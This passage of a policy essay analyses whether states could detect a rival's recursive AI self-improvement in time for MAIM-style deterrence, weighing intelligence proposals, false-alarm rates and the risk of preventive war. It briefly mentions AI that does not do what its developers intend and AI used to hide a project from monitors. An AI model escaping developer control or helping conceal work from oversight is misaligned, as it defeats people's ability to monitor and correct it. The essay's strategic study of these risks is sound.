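States would have to save the most time on detection and assessment, which take three and a half of the five months in the example. In the AI Frontiers essay, Arnold doubts that states can detect and assess progress well, for four reasons. They can count chips and datacentres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter more. Progress may come in sudden bursts. Research is spread across many companies and sites. Spying for deterrence looks much like stealing secrets to win the race, so it may itself provoke a conflict.

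Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which was much cheaper to develop than comparable American models. It reportedly surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, which suggests that intelligence agencies had given them no clear warning. R1 wasn't secret, and it was only a modest advance compared with what a recursion could produce.

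To improve American intelligence on Chinese AI, IFP proposed in 2026 that the NSA, CIA and FBI devote more resources to Chinese laboratories, regulators and chip companies, and bring the specialists together in a single organisation. Analysts there would have access to all the raw intelligence on Chinese technology and would warn senior officials when AI development in China posed an imminent risk. IFP also wants the agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors, supply-chain records, intercepted communications and human sources to locate large stocks of foreign chips and find out what they are being used for. It compares this to tracking the material for nuclear weapons.

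These proposals address real weaknesses. Combining a supply-chain record with an intercepted message could save weeks if the analysts already work together. But IFP gives no estimate of how much faster a warning would come, and its proposals would mainly help the United States watch China. China is the country more likely to need a fast response as long as American companies lead.

The same IFP report recommends stronger security for American model weights and better counterintelligence at American companies, including operations to mislead foreign spies. Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task because security at Western laboratories is so poor. Better security would lengthen China's response time and could leave Chinese officials less certain about what they were seeing. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should stop short of the highest level of security so that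 other nations can still see what is happening, though this is unlikely to appeal to many American officials.

AI could speed up intelligence work by translating intercepts, searching satellite images and finding patterns in purchases. It could also help a company hide its work or produce convincing disinformation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) examines the same contest between detection and concealment in secret nuclear programmes. Its model assumes that a programme has a 50 per cent chance of detection when the technologies for hiding and finding it are equally advanced. A recursion would favour concealment, because the country running it would have the better AI and could use it to hide the work.

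### What haste does to the risk of attack

A state with too little time to investigate can attack before it is sure. Suppose one in ten suspicious episodes is a real recursion. If a careful assessment detects 90 per cent of the real ones and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others, a third of its alarms are false. If a rushed assessment detects just as many real ones but raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of the others, two-thirds of its alarms are false, and a state that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a company that had not begun a recursion.

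Arnold describes how this could reinforce itself, as each side may decide to attack first because it thinks the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is close. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes early or mistaken escalation more likely, but argue that the race itself causes this and would do so even without MAIM. They add that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

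The likelihood of such a war is uncertain. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways it could begin and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If they are right, the danger may be greater after the leading state has built AGI, when it has a few months to stop its rival from doing the same.

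The risk of attack depends heavily on how fast leaders expect events to move. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes a later RAND version of this research, which puts the odds of attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. The case for deterring recursion encourages these beliefs. A government persuaded by it would watch for a recursion more carefully but would also have stronger reasons to strike early.

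Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Better monitoring could therefore make deliberate attacks more likely, even while it helped prevent mistaken ones.

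The remedies conflict too. According to Clark's account, the RAND researchers recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant datacentres, because a state has less to gain from attacking a project it can't destroy. But MAIM depends on datacentres staying vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Hardening would make a hurried attack less tempting, but a rival would also need longer to stop a real recursion, and with a six-month lead there may be only a month to spare.

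A shared fear of losing control could make restraint easier to agree on. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. In some of them, both sides sabotage each other, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike adds instability. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes risks that threaten everyone and accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intend.
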